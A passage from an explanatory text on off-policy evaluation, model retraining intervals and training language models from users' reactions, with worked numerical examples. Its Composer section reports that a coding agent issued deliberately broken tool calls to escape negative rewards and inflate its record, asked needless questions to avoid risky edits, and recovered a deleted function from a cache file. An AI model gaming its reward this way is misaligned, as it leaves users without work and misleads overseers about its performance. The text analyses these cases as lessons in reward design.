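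Doubly robust estimators add a model that predicts the reward. They start from the model's predictions for the new policy and use the weights only to correct its errors:

estimated value = average of [predicted reward under π + weight × (actual reward − predicted reward for the logged action)]

Suppose the model predicts that 18% of enthusiasts and 8% of others will click B, and both predictions are slightly wrong. It predicts that 13% of all readers would click if everyone were shown B. The enthusiasts who saw B clicked 8 more times than predicted, and the others who saw it clicked 3 fewer times. Dividing each difference by the share of that group that saw B gives 8/0.8 = 10 and −3/0.2 = −15. The total correction is −5 clicks per 1,000 readers, which lowers the estimate to 12.5%.

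Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that the method gives accurate values if either the reward model or the model of the past policy is good. If someone had logged a propensity of 0.1 instead of 0.2 for the others, plain weighting would give 15%, but with a reward model that had the correct click rates, the errors would average zero and the estimate would stay at 12.5%. The method also usually reduces variance, because prediction errors tend to be smaller than rewards. It helps little with the reader whose propensity is 0.001, because a click from that reader would still produce an error of 0.92, multiplied by 1,000.

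Lending is a hard case for these methods because a lender that follows its scorecard gives rejected applicants a propensity of zero, and no weight can make up for people who are missing from the data. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for sample selection often fail under selective labels, even if no hidden factor influenced the decisions. Kozodoi and colleagues found results consistent with this when they used each method to predict the bad rate among a model's approvals and compared the prediction with the randomly approved loans. The typical error was 3.6 percentage points when they ignored rejected applicants, 3.2 with reweighting, and 11.7 with a doubly robust estimator that they had to adapt for credit.

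Their own method cut the error to 1.3 points. It keeps the rejected applicants in the test set, assigns them labels at random many times according to a prior estimate of their risk, such as the current scorecard's, and averages the results. They also tried inferring labels for a small, carefully selected group of rejected applicants and adding those to the training data, which lowered the bad rate among approvals from 23.9% to 22.1%. In their profit model, with an average loan of $375 and half the money lost on each default, better training was worth about $3 per loan and better evaluation about $29. The dollar figures depend on assumed loan terms. The comparison between methods is firmer, but it required the 1,967 random approvals. A lender without such a sample has to trust that its rejected applicants behave as its prior assumes.

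### Position bias

Clicks in a ranked list also depend on an item's position, which the system chooses. Bottou and colleagues point out that ads in the main column of a search page are more likely to attract attention than those at the side, which makes them more likely both to be clicked and to annoy the user. A model trained on raw clicks will tend to learn that whatever the old ranking put first is good.

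A common correction assumes that users click an item only if they look at its position and then find the item appealing. Suppose users look at the first position 90% of the time and the third 30% of the time. If the item in first place gets 9 clicks per 100 views and the item in third gets 6, their appeal is 9%/0.9 = 10% and 6%/0.3 = 20%, so the third item should rank above the first. This division works like inverse propensity scoring, with the probability of looking in place of the propensity. A team can estimate that probability by swapping items between positions at random and comparing their clicks. The assumption is crude because a user who finds a good answer at the top may never look further down.

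Weighting whole rankings is rarely practical. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so each order would have a tiny propensity if the system picked one uniformly at random. Many production rankers, however, always return the same order for the same input. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing methods that depend on randomness in the log become severely biased in this case. *Beyond IPS* (2026) covers advertising systems that logged no propensities, and aims to identify which candidate policies are most worth testing live when few tests are available. It assumes that the team can replay each candidate on the logged requests, and that a given ad in a given context would earn the same rewards as before.

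### Choosing at random on purpose

All of the weighting methods need a policy that explores, meaning it sometimes departs from its model's recommendation. The simplest such policy, ε-greedy, picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one that looks best. With 20 articles and ε at 10%, the favourite has a propensity of 0.905 and each of the others 0.005, so a click on one of the others can get a weight of 200.

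Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used a more selective method of exploration that estimates each article's click rate and a margin of uncertainty. It shows the article whose estimate plus margin is highest, which gives new articles a chance until their margins shrink. In offline tests on traffic from Yahoo's front page, it got 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm that ignored what was known about each reader. But its choice is fixed for a given history, so its own log would be no use for inverse propensity scoring.

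The Yahoo team tested the new algorithm on a log of other visitors, to whom the site had shown articles completely at random. Their evaluation program kept an event from this log only if the new algorithm would have chosen the same article. With K articles, it keeps one event in K on average. The dataset in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) has about 40 million events, with about 20 articles available at any moment, which leaves roughly 2 million events to use. To avoid position bias, Li and colleagues counted only clicks on the story in the main slot.

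The experiment on Bing shows that much milder randomization can be enough. An ad had to reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear in the main column. For each page, Bottou and colleagues multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. They could then estimate the effect of lowering the reserves by 18% by giving more weight to pages with low multipliers. Under their formula, a page with a multiplier of 0.8 gets a weight of about 1.2, and a page with a multiplier of 1.5 gets a weight of about 0.3.

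The researchers checked the estimates by lowering the reserves by about 18% on a second, equally large share of traffic. The measured numbers of ads and clicks, and the revenue, closely matched the predictions. A third share ran without randomisation, to show how the randomisation affected results. The random multipliers had slightly increased the number of ads in the main column, but the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant. The estimates became much less certain for reserves outside the range the experiment had explored. The estimates also left out slower effects, such as advertisers changing their bids or users learning to ignore the ads.

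The team later based the weights on the page the user saw instead of the multiplier used to produce it. If multipliers of 0.8 and 1.0 produce the same ads in the same places, the user's clicks can't depend on which of the two the system drew. Weighting by page makes the weights vary less, so estimates from the same data stay precise over a wider range of reserves.

How a team randomises matters as much as how often. When a system chooses uniformly among K actions, weighting turns a reward between 0 and 1 into one between 0 and K, according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). In an example in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), uniform logging with a small sample often produced extremely low or high estimates for a policy that chose only among the ten best actions. It makes sense to concentrate random choices on actions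 that a future policy might plausibly take.

Netflix still relies on the basic method. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company chooses the picture that represents each film or series. A small share of traffic gets pictures from a randomised policy with exactly known propensities, and inverse propensity scoring on that share is the main offline measure. The engineers call exact logging the most important ingredient for offline results that track live ones. Their new model, which handles all five picture formats and uses added information about image content, raised the offline score by 5.7% for one format and by 1% to 2% for two others, and hardly changed it for the remaining two. In a live test of at least four weeks, their overall measure of how well members discover titles rose by 0.127%. Two partial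 versions of the model had also raised the offline score for some formats, by up to 2.2%, but had no clear effect live. Good offline estimates can help decide what to test, but these would have predicted the size of the live gain poorly.

Random exploration does much more harm in lending than in choosing which picture to show a viewer, because a loan that the lender expects to fail can badly hurt both sides. Monedo's 1,967 random approvals produced about 530 more bad loans than they would have at the rate of its ordinary loans, and each of those also meant a person in arrears. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) still argues that lenders need to go against their algorithm's recommendations at times, because populations change (average American credit scores have been rising) and historical scores may carry old discrimination forward. A lender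 can limit the harm by exploring with small loans to applicants just below its threshold, but it then learns little about anyone further down. Refusing qualified people at random would be harder to justify, and with selective labels it is also pointless, since a refusal produces no data.

In medicine, the acceptable amount of randomness depends on the action. Doctors mostly test patients they already suspect of having a disease, so a hospital could learn a lot by giving a cheap, harmless test to a few other patients chosen at random. It could not ethically withhold an effective treatment at random to improve a training set. Randomised treatment is defensible when doctors don't know which option is better and patients have agreed to take part.

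In Ben-Michael and colleagues' approach, as D'Amour describes it, a trial randomises whether the human expert gets the model's advice. The expert decides in either case, so no serious decision is left to chance or to a machine. In the lending example, suppose a second group of officers, with advice, handles 1,000 similar applicants and approves 420 of the 500 whom the model would accept. Of these, 350 repay and 70 default. The first group's loans showed that at least 360 of the 500 would repay, and the second group's show that at least 70 would default, so the possible default rate for the model acting alone narrows from 8–28% to 14–28%.

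## Choosing when to retrain and how much past data to keep

Even a log with good labels and known propensities contains only past data, so a model trained on it can become outdated. The team has to choose what triggers retraining, which stored data to use, and whether to start from scratch or from the current checkpoint (the live model's saved parameters).

### What sets off a retraining

The simplest approach is to retrain on a schedule, such as every night or on the first of each month. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) contrasts this periodic retraining with "informed" retraining, which a monitoring program triggers. The program can track the model's error rate and start retraining when it passes a limit. Measuring the error rate requires labels, which may arrive weeks late, so other monitors raise an alarm when the inputs change. A system can also update its parameters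 continuously as feedback comes in, as Gmail did with its reputation scores in 2007.

Input drift is a change in P(x), or how often each kind of input occurs. If a club starts sending its members long newsletters that they all want, the provider's mail has drifted. The relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), can change separately. If scammers take over the accounts of people in users' address books, messages from those accounts may have the same features as before, but more of them are spam. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) reserves the term "concept drift" for changes in P(y | x), but other authors use it for any change in the data, so a "concept drift detector" may monitor either distribution.

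A common test for input drift is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value v of a feature, it compares the share of old examples at or below v with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap:

D = max over v of |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|

With n old and m new examples, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if D is greater than about 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)). Suppose the feature is message length, and 40% of 1,000 training messages and 52% of 1,000 new ones are 500 characters or shorter. If that is the widest gap, D is 0.12, which is above the limit of 0.061, so the test raises an alarm. With only 100 messages of each kind, the limit would be 0.19 and the same gap would not raise an alarm. With a million of each, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be enough. The test detects whether two distributions differ, which they nearly always do at a large provider.

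Such an alarm can go off without any loss of accuracy, because the model may give the changed feature little weight or may already handle the newly common inputs well. Dasari found this in a dataset of 590,000 online payments with 428 features. Between the first and second half of the data, 190 features had shifted at the much stricter 0.1% level, but accuracy did not consistently fall. In his synthetic data, accuracy fell even though the inputs always came from the same distribution. Only the rule for labelling them changed, so no test on the inputs could have detected the change. Accuracy was about 76% before the change, and a frozen model got only 49% of cases right after an abrupt one.

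Dasari also compared triggers, in 3,933 simulated runs with a simple linear model and a fixed budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The triggers were a schedule, an error limit, and ADWIN, a detector that splits a window of recent errors in two and compares the averages. After an abrupt change in the synthetic data, accuracy was 70% with the schedule, 62% with the error limit and 61% with ADWIN. The error limit tended to react to noise and use up its budget before the change. ADWIN often missed gradual changes. When the model also updated itself after every example, the choice of trigger made almost no difference, and never retraining did just as well.

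The hard budget probably exaggerates the advantage of a schedule, since a real team could raise its error limit after a few false alarms. But the simulation also supplied every label immediately, which would favour the error limit and ADWIN. Alarms did better in other studies. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of forecasts of computing capacity, a drift alarm avoided between half and two-thirds of the monthly retrainings, mostly with similar accuracy, although one machine's forecasts were substantially better with monthly retraining. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a learned trigger beat a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, even with delayed labels. A schedule is a sensible default, and an alarm is worth adopting only if it does better than a schedule on the team's own data.

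### Which data, and from which starting point

A full-history run trains on everything in the log, while a sliding window drops data older than a set age, for example a month. Suppose 20% of messages containing a certain phrase were spam for eleven months, and 60% were in the twelfth. If the number of these messages was the same each month, a full-history model learns a rate of 23%, while a model trained on a one-month window learns 60%. But the window has only a twelfth of the data, so its estimates are much noisier, and it includes no examples of last spring's tax scams.

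Training from scratch is expensive. A warm start instead continues from an existing checkpoint and usually needs fewer steps. *TubiFM* (2026) describes a streaming service's ranking model that is retrained every day on recent data, and reports that warm starts shortened training with comparable results online. The makers of the coding tool Cursor have released new checkpoints every few hours, as the next section discusses.

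The danger of a warm start is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what the model learned from old data. The small spam filter from the first section shows how this can happen. Its parameters were b = −1, w₁ = 2.5 for the word "invoice" and w₂ = −3 for a sender in the address book. When a wave of parcel scams arrives, the team trains the filter on a batch of mail from strangers that doesn't contain "invoice", 90% of it spam. Both features are 0 throughout the batch, so only b can change. Training raises b from −1 to 2.2, which raises the spam probability of these messages from 27% to 90%.

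But b is part of every score. An invoice from a friend used to score −1.5, or an 18% chance of spam. It now scores 1.7, or 85%, so it goes to the spam folder. The batch contained no such message, so this error did not show up in the loss.

Replay prevents much of this by mixing a sample of old examples into the new batch. Friends' invoices, labelled as wanted, then add to the loss when b rises, and training adjusts the other parameters to compensate. With b = 2.2, w₁ = −0.7 and w₂ = −3, for example, the filter catches the parcel scams and scores all invoices exactly as before. The spam probability of friends' other mail rises from 2% to 31%, which is still below the threshold. Too much replay makes the filter slow to learn the new scam, because old mail from strangers, only 27% of it spam, pulls b back down.

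Regularisation penalises changes to the parameters instead. One version is elastic weight consolidation, a baseline method in *Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction* (2025). It minimises

loss on new data + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the parameter's value before the update, Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old predictions depend on it, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The update needs no old examples, which helps if the provider has had to delete them. In the spam example, though, the penalty could only hold b back. Nothing in the batch would move w₁ or w₂, so the filter would have to let through more parcel scams to save friends' invoices.

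*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites an image-classification study that compared warm-started training with training afresh. By the tenth stage, the gap between the two was about 17 points when the researchers replayed none of the earlier data, but negligible when they replayed all of it. In *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh* (2025), language models had to find the relevant files in a changing code base. Smaller steps and shorter training runs also often reduced forgetting there, while the models still learned the changes.

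Netflix combines several of these choices in training the model that builds its homepage, as Wang, Pan and colleagues describe in *GenPage* (2026). It periodically runs a large training job on a broad window of history. Between these jobs, it continues training from the latest checkpoint each day on the newest day's data and a sample of older data.

Some models train too slowly for a full daily update. The shopping model in *TBGRecall* (2025) took up to five days to train on one day of new data, so its developers divided the users at random into ten groups. Each run trains on the last ten days of data from one group and finishes in less than a day. After ten runs, the model has trained on data from every user.

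### How much freshness is worth

The classic measurement of how click predictions worsen as a model ages comes from *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014). Facebook's researchers trained models on one day of data and tested them on each of the next six days. Predictions got worse as the gap grew, and training daily instead of weekly lowered normalised entropy by about 1%. Normalised entropy is a model's average loss divided by the loss from always predicting the overall click rate, so lower is better. The type of model mattered more, since combining decision trees with logistic regression beat either method alone by over 3%.

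By 2022, ByteDance was sending new parameters to its live recommendation models at intervals of minutes. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, simulated the benefit on a week of public data from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days, then went through the last two in order, predicting each slice before training on it. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one:

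| Updates | AUC |
|---|---|
| None after day five | about 79.4% |
| Every 5 hours | 79.66% |
| Every hour | 79.78% |
| Every 30 minutes | 79.80% |

Most of the gain came from updating every five hours, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 points. In a live test on an advertising model, Liu and colleagues report an "AUC improvement" of 14% to 18% from continuous training. The simulation is better evidence, because the live figure is at least 30 times the simulation's relative gain and they don't explain how they calculated it.

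*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect on the same Criteo data. Over an hour of use, average AUC was 2.24% lower without updates than with updates every ten minutes. The loss was 0.19% on another public dataset and 1.29% on data from ByteDance. The Monolith simulation found a loss of less than 0.5% from two days without updates, so the result must depend heavily on the set-up. One possible reason for the difference is that Yu and colleagues started each round from a checkpoint of the first day, so the model had more left to learn.

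Network speed also limits how often a model can be updated. In the ByteDance system that Yu and colleagues examined, more than 10% of the parameters in the largest tables changed within ten minutes. Sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit network takes over 26 minutes, by which time the parameters are out of date again. Yu and colleagues instead train small corrections directly on the machines that make the predictions.

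Two papers measured how much models lose over longer periods without retraining. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) tested an ad-ranking model with its parameters frozen for up to four days. Its advantage over the company's existing model, 0.81% of normalised entropy in the main comparison, shrank almost linearly, by about 0.05 percentage points a day. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) report that a six-month-old checkpoint at Yandex lost 3.40 points of its gain. Retraining that model regularly mattered more than refreshing its stored summaries of users' histories.

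Parts of one model can age at different speeds. *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) reports that a pretrained table of parameters raised AUC by 0.09% when new, by 0.04% after three months and not at all after six. ByteDance updated the parameters for individual users and items every few minutes at most, but updated the parameters shared across users and items only once a day.

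Nearly all of this evidence comes from advertising and recommendation companies testing their own systems, in markets where products and tastes change daily. A hospital or a bank can't rely on these companies' decay rates, but it can measure its own by freezing a model and testing it on each later week's data once the labels are available.

### Calculating an interval

Drift alarms do not account for the cost of retraining. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) tested this on electricity-price data in *When to retrain a machine learning model*. The drift detector ADWIN triggered one retraining on average, whether retraining was cheap or expensive. The best schedule in hindsight used an average of 5.6 retrainings when they were cheap and none when they were expensive. Regol and colleagues therefore minimise the combined cost of retraining and errors.

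A simple version assumes that each day of staleness adds the same daily loss, k, and that each retraining costs c. A model retrained every T days is T/2 days old on average, so

average cost per day = c/T + k × T/2

which is lowest at T = √(2c/k). Suppose an advertising company earns €1 million a day, each extra day of staleness costs 0.01% of that (€100), and a retraining costs €800 in computing and staff time. The best interval is √(1,600/100) = 4 days, at a cost of €400 a day. Daily retraining would cost €850 a day and weekly retraining €464. The exact interval isn't critical, because retraining every three or five days costs at most €17 a day more than every four.

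The €100 is the least certain input because decay is usually measured in AUC or entropy, and converting that to money requires another estimate. Yu and colleagues cite industry studies in which AUC gains of 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%. If a day of staleness cost the company 1% of its revenue, the best interval would be about ten hours.

The straight line is also an assumption, since Ploshkin and colleagues measured only four days. A sudden change, such as a new scam, can do more harm in an afternoon than ordinary ageing does in a month, which is a good reason to keep an alarm even with a well-chosen schedule.

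The formula also leaves out the risk of each release. If one release in 50 causes €20,000 of damage, the expected cost is €400 per release, which raises c to €1,200 and the best interval to 4.9 days. A release can do harm even when the software works. *Trinity* (2026), which describes a recommendation system for new users, reports that some days' data are so noisy that training on them makes the model worse. The system's developers keep the old checkpoint unless the new one has a higher AUC and its predicted click rates still roughly match the actual ones.

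Training time also adds to the cost. If a new model goes live a day after its data ends, every schedule costs another €100 a day, but the best interval stays the same. The problem is worse if a run takes longer than the interval. In one of Dasari's simulations, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps but took 520, so the system skipped every other scheduled run.

If a model will soon be replaced, even one retraining may not be worth its cost. Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where α is the cost of a retraining relative to the cost of errors, and L is the most that data one period newer can change the error. In the example, α/L is 800/100 = 8, and its square root is about 2.8. Over three days the limit is therefore 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 retrainings, so a company that will replace the whole model in three days should not retrain the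 old one.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the model does not cause the drift. If the model's own predictions cause some of it, retraining more often can change how fast the data change.

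## Updating a language model from its users' reactions

When developers train a language model on its users' reactions, every update makes the logged reactions out of date. The standard training method needs reactions to the current version's output, which differs from the previous version's. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, has published some of the most detailed accounts of how a team handles this problem.

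### When Cursor Tab should suggest code

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses Tab to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. The code written so far is often not enough to predict the next edit, and a wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, so the model should sometimes suggest nothing.

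One solution is a second model that estimates the chance of acceptance and hides weak suggestions. Jain cites a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival product, which found a small filter with 11 inputs that skipped any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make fewer bad suggestions, by giving each outcome a reward. In Jain's illustrative version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

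0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward suggests code only above that level. The average reward for a suggestion is 0.15 at p = 40% and −0.15 at p = 10%. A team could set a different threshold t by using rewards of 1 − t and −t. Tab's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it jumps to another place in the code, so its actual threshold may not be 25%.

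Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. The policy π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ takes action a, such as showing a particular suggestion, when the user's code is in state s. The model chooses partly at random, users react, and training makes actions with positive rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely. If J(θ) is the average reward and R(s, a) the reward for one action, then

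∇J(θ) = average of [∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope with respect to each parameter, so ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of action a. The formula follows from the identity ∇π = π × ∇ log π, which turns a sum over every possible action into an average over the actions the policy takes. Developers can estimate that average from logged suggestions and clicks, without a model of how users decide.

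Suppose a single parameter sets how often Tab shows a certain completion, using the same logistic formula as the spam filter in the first section, and Tab currently shows it half the time. Each acceptance raises the parameter by 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, each rejection lowers it by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and a request where Tab shows nothing leaves it unchanged. If users accept 40% of the time, the average change per request is 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.375 − 0.6 × 0.125) = 0.0375, so Tab shows the completion more often.

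If Tab shows a completion at a rate of q, the average push is q(1 − q)(p − 0.25), which is almost zero when q is close to 0. At q = 1% it is about 0.0015, so Tab would be slow to bring back a completion it had nearly stopped showing, even if users now wanted it. The spam folder caused a similar problem.

### Why the log has to come from the current version

The average in the formula runs over the actions of the policy that the developers are training. After an update, the log contains the previous version's actions instead. In this invented example, users would accept completion A 45% of the time and completion B 35% of the time:

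| Action | Average reward | How often the old version chose it | How often the new version chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show A | 0.20 | 10% | 50% |
| Show B | 0.10 | 80% | 40% |
| Show nothing | 0 | 10% | 10% |

In a standard model that scores each action and converts the scores to probabilities, showing A raises A's score by (1 − 0.5) times the reward, and showing B lowers A's score by 0.5 times the reward. On the new version's own data, the average change in A's score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.10 = +0.03. On the old version's log, it is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.10 = −0.03. Training on the old log would make the better completion rarer just because the old version seldom showed it.

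Weighting the old log by its propensities would restore the +0.03 but make the estimates noisier. Cursor mostly avoids the problem by collecting new data. In September 2025, the company took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather the data for the next training step.

Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative change, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Suppose users had been accepting 250 of every 1,000 suggestions. They would now accept 253 of 790, while rejected suggestions would fall from 750 to 537. The benefit is almost entirely fewer interruptions, which the reward was designed to achieve.

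### Composer and its five-hour cycle

Cursor's Composer is an agent that carries out whole coding tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. Developers usually train such agents on simulated tasks, because a computer is fairly easy to simulate. The person who directs the agent is much harder to simulate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, describe training on real users' sessions instead, in a cycle of five stages:

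1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. Its software turns users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust all the model's parameters and applies the changes.
4. The team runs the new checkpoint through test suites, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for regressions.
5. If the results are good, the team deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

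One round takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues still describe the training signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an outside team's open version of this kind of training, notes that a live request, unlike a simulated one, usually gets one response and one reaction. This rules out GRPO, a popular method that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. Without that comparison, it is harder to tell whether a low reward came from a poor response or a hard task.

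In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The post includes no sample sizes or margins of error, and it is unclear whether the changes are relative. If they are, and 80% of edits had stayed before, 81.8% would have stayed after. The share could also rise because the agent avoids risky edits, which the team found Composer doing at one point.

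### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way the designers did not want. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases they found and fixed.

Composer issues tool calls to read files and run commands, and some of these calls are invalid. The team originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for them.

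An example with invented numbers shows why this was advantageous. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. If the chance of success is p, a valid attempt scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. A discarded example scores 0, which is better than attempting the task whenever p is below 50%. At a 20% chance of success, for instance, a valid attempt scores −0.6 on average. Broken calls can become more likely without any update rewarding them directly, because each recorded failure makes a valid attempt at such tasks less likely and shifts the probability to whatever else the model might do, including broken calls.

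Discarding these examples would also make the training records look better. Suppose the agent gets 50 hard tasks with a 20% chance of success and 50 easy ones with a 90% chance. If it tries them all, it completes 55 and fails 45, for an average reward of 0.10. If it breaks off every hard task, it completes only 45 tasks for users, but the average reward rises to 0.80 because the records contain only the easy tasks, with 45 successes and 5 failures.

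The team fixed this by including broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, like any other failure, the agent does better by trying whenever it has any chance of success. On the task with a 20% chance of success, trying scores −0.6 on average, compared with −1 for a broken call.

Clarifying questions caused a similar problem. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in the reward function, the reward never went back to favouring edits. Unless someone intervened, the share of responses with edits would drop steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, though the post doesn't say how.

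This was harder to fix than the broken calls, because a question is sometimes the right response to an ambiguous request. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.2 for each question would make the agent ask only when its chance of success is below 40%. A penalty of 0.8 would lower that threshold to 10% and encourage hasty edits. Neither penalty distinguishes unclear requests from clear but difficult ones, and only the unclear ones call for a question.

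Tab's reward has the same structure, with 0 for showing nothing, and it works as intended there because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing. Composer's users have asked for something, so doing nothing is a kind of failure, but a reward of 0 makes it look neutral.

Cursor reported all the Tab and Composer results itself, and it doesn't seem to have published newer figures for the five-hour cycle. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes more reward hacking, this time on synthetic tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor and SpaceXAI then jointly trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering many kinds of user interactions with code and software tools. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok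 Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### Learning from what users write

A reward for a whole session is a single number, but an agent's session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more precise signal. The training program inserts a short hint at the turn where the mistake happened, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities at that turn without the hint.

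Users often supply such hints themselves. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers with a full sentence, and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. Let x be the conversation up to the answer, y the answer and o the complaint. The method shows the same model x and o together, and calculates how likely each token of the original answer would have been if the model had known about the complaint. Each token then gets its own score, called an advantage:

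Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens of y) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens of y)]

If the word "YES" had a probability of 0.7 without the complaint and 0.8 with it, its advantage is +0.13. If the probability of the comma that began the rest of the sentence fell from 0.6 to 0.05, its advantage is −2.48. These scores replace the reward in the policy gradient, so training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the unwanted words much less likely. The researchers call the method self-distillation because the model with the extra message acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

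An unrelated follow-up changes the model very little. When a user who had asked for an email next asked for 27 × 4, the advantages of the email's tokens were close to zero. Developers therefore don't need a separate program to identify feedback. But the method depends on the model interpreting the follow-up correctly, and it has no protection against wrong or malicious complaints. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in this way.

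For training, they took about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a collection selected for signs of user feedback, and split them into roughly 50,000 sets of context, answer and follow-up. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data were off-policy, and nobody had recorded the probabilities needed to correct for that. The researchers accepted the resulting bias. They tested the method on four open models, including Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters:

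| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | IFEval (following instructions) | ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| After training on selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| After training on random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
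| After training on selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| After copying the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

The gains are mostly small, and the smaller Qwen model got worse at maths and coding. Two versions of Olmo3, another open model, improved by less than two points on nearly every test. The last row gives the most informative comparison. It shows that Qwen3-4B did much worse on every test when the researchers trained it to imitate the logged answers without using the users' reactions. Older models had written some of those answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A log of conversations can therefore help or harm a model, depending on whether training uses the reactions or just the answers.

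The same method can adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who wanted short, casual summaries. After 50 interactions, the adapted Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 interactions it won over 95%. When the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new one. But Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the answers, so these figures show how quickly a model can learn another model's preference, which is more consistent than a real person's.

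In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) add a step before training, in which the model reads records of its past attempts and writes general lessons from them. The model then learns to respond without the lessons as a frozen copy would respond with them. The developers release the updated model, collect new attempts and repeat the process. The method requires text that describes what happened, but no reward.

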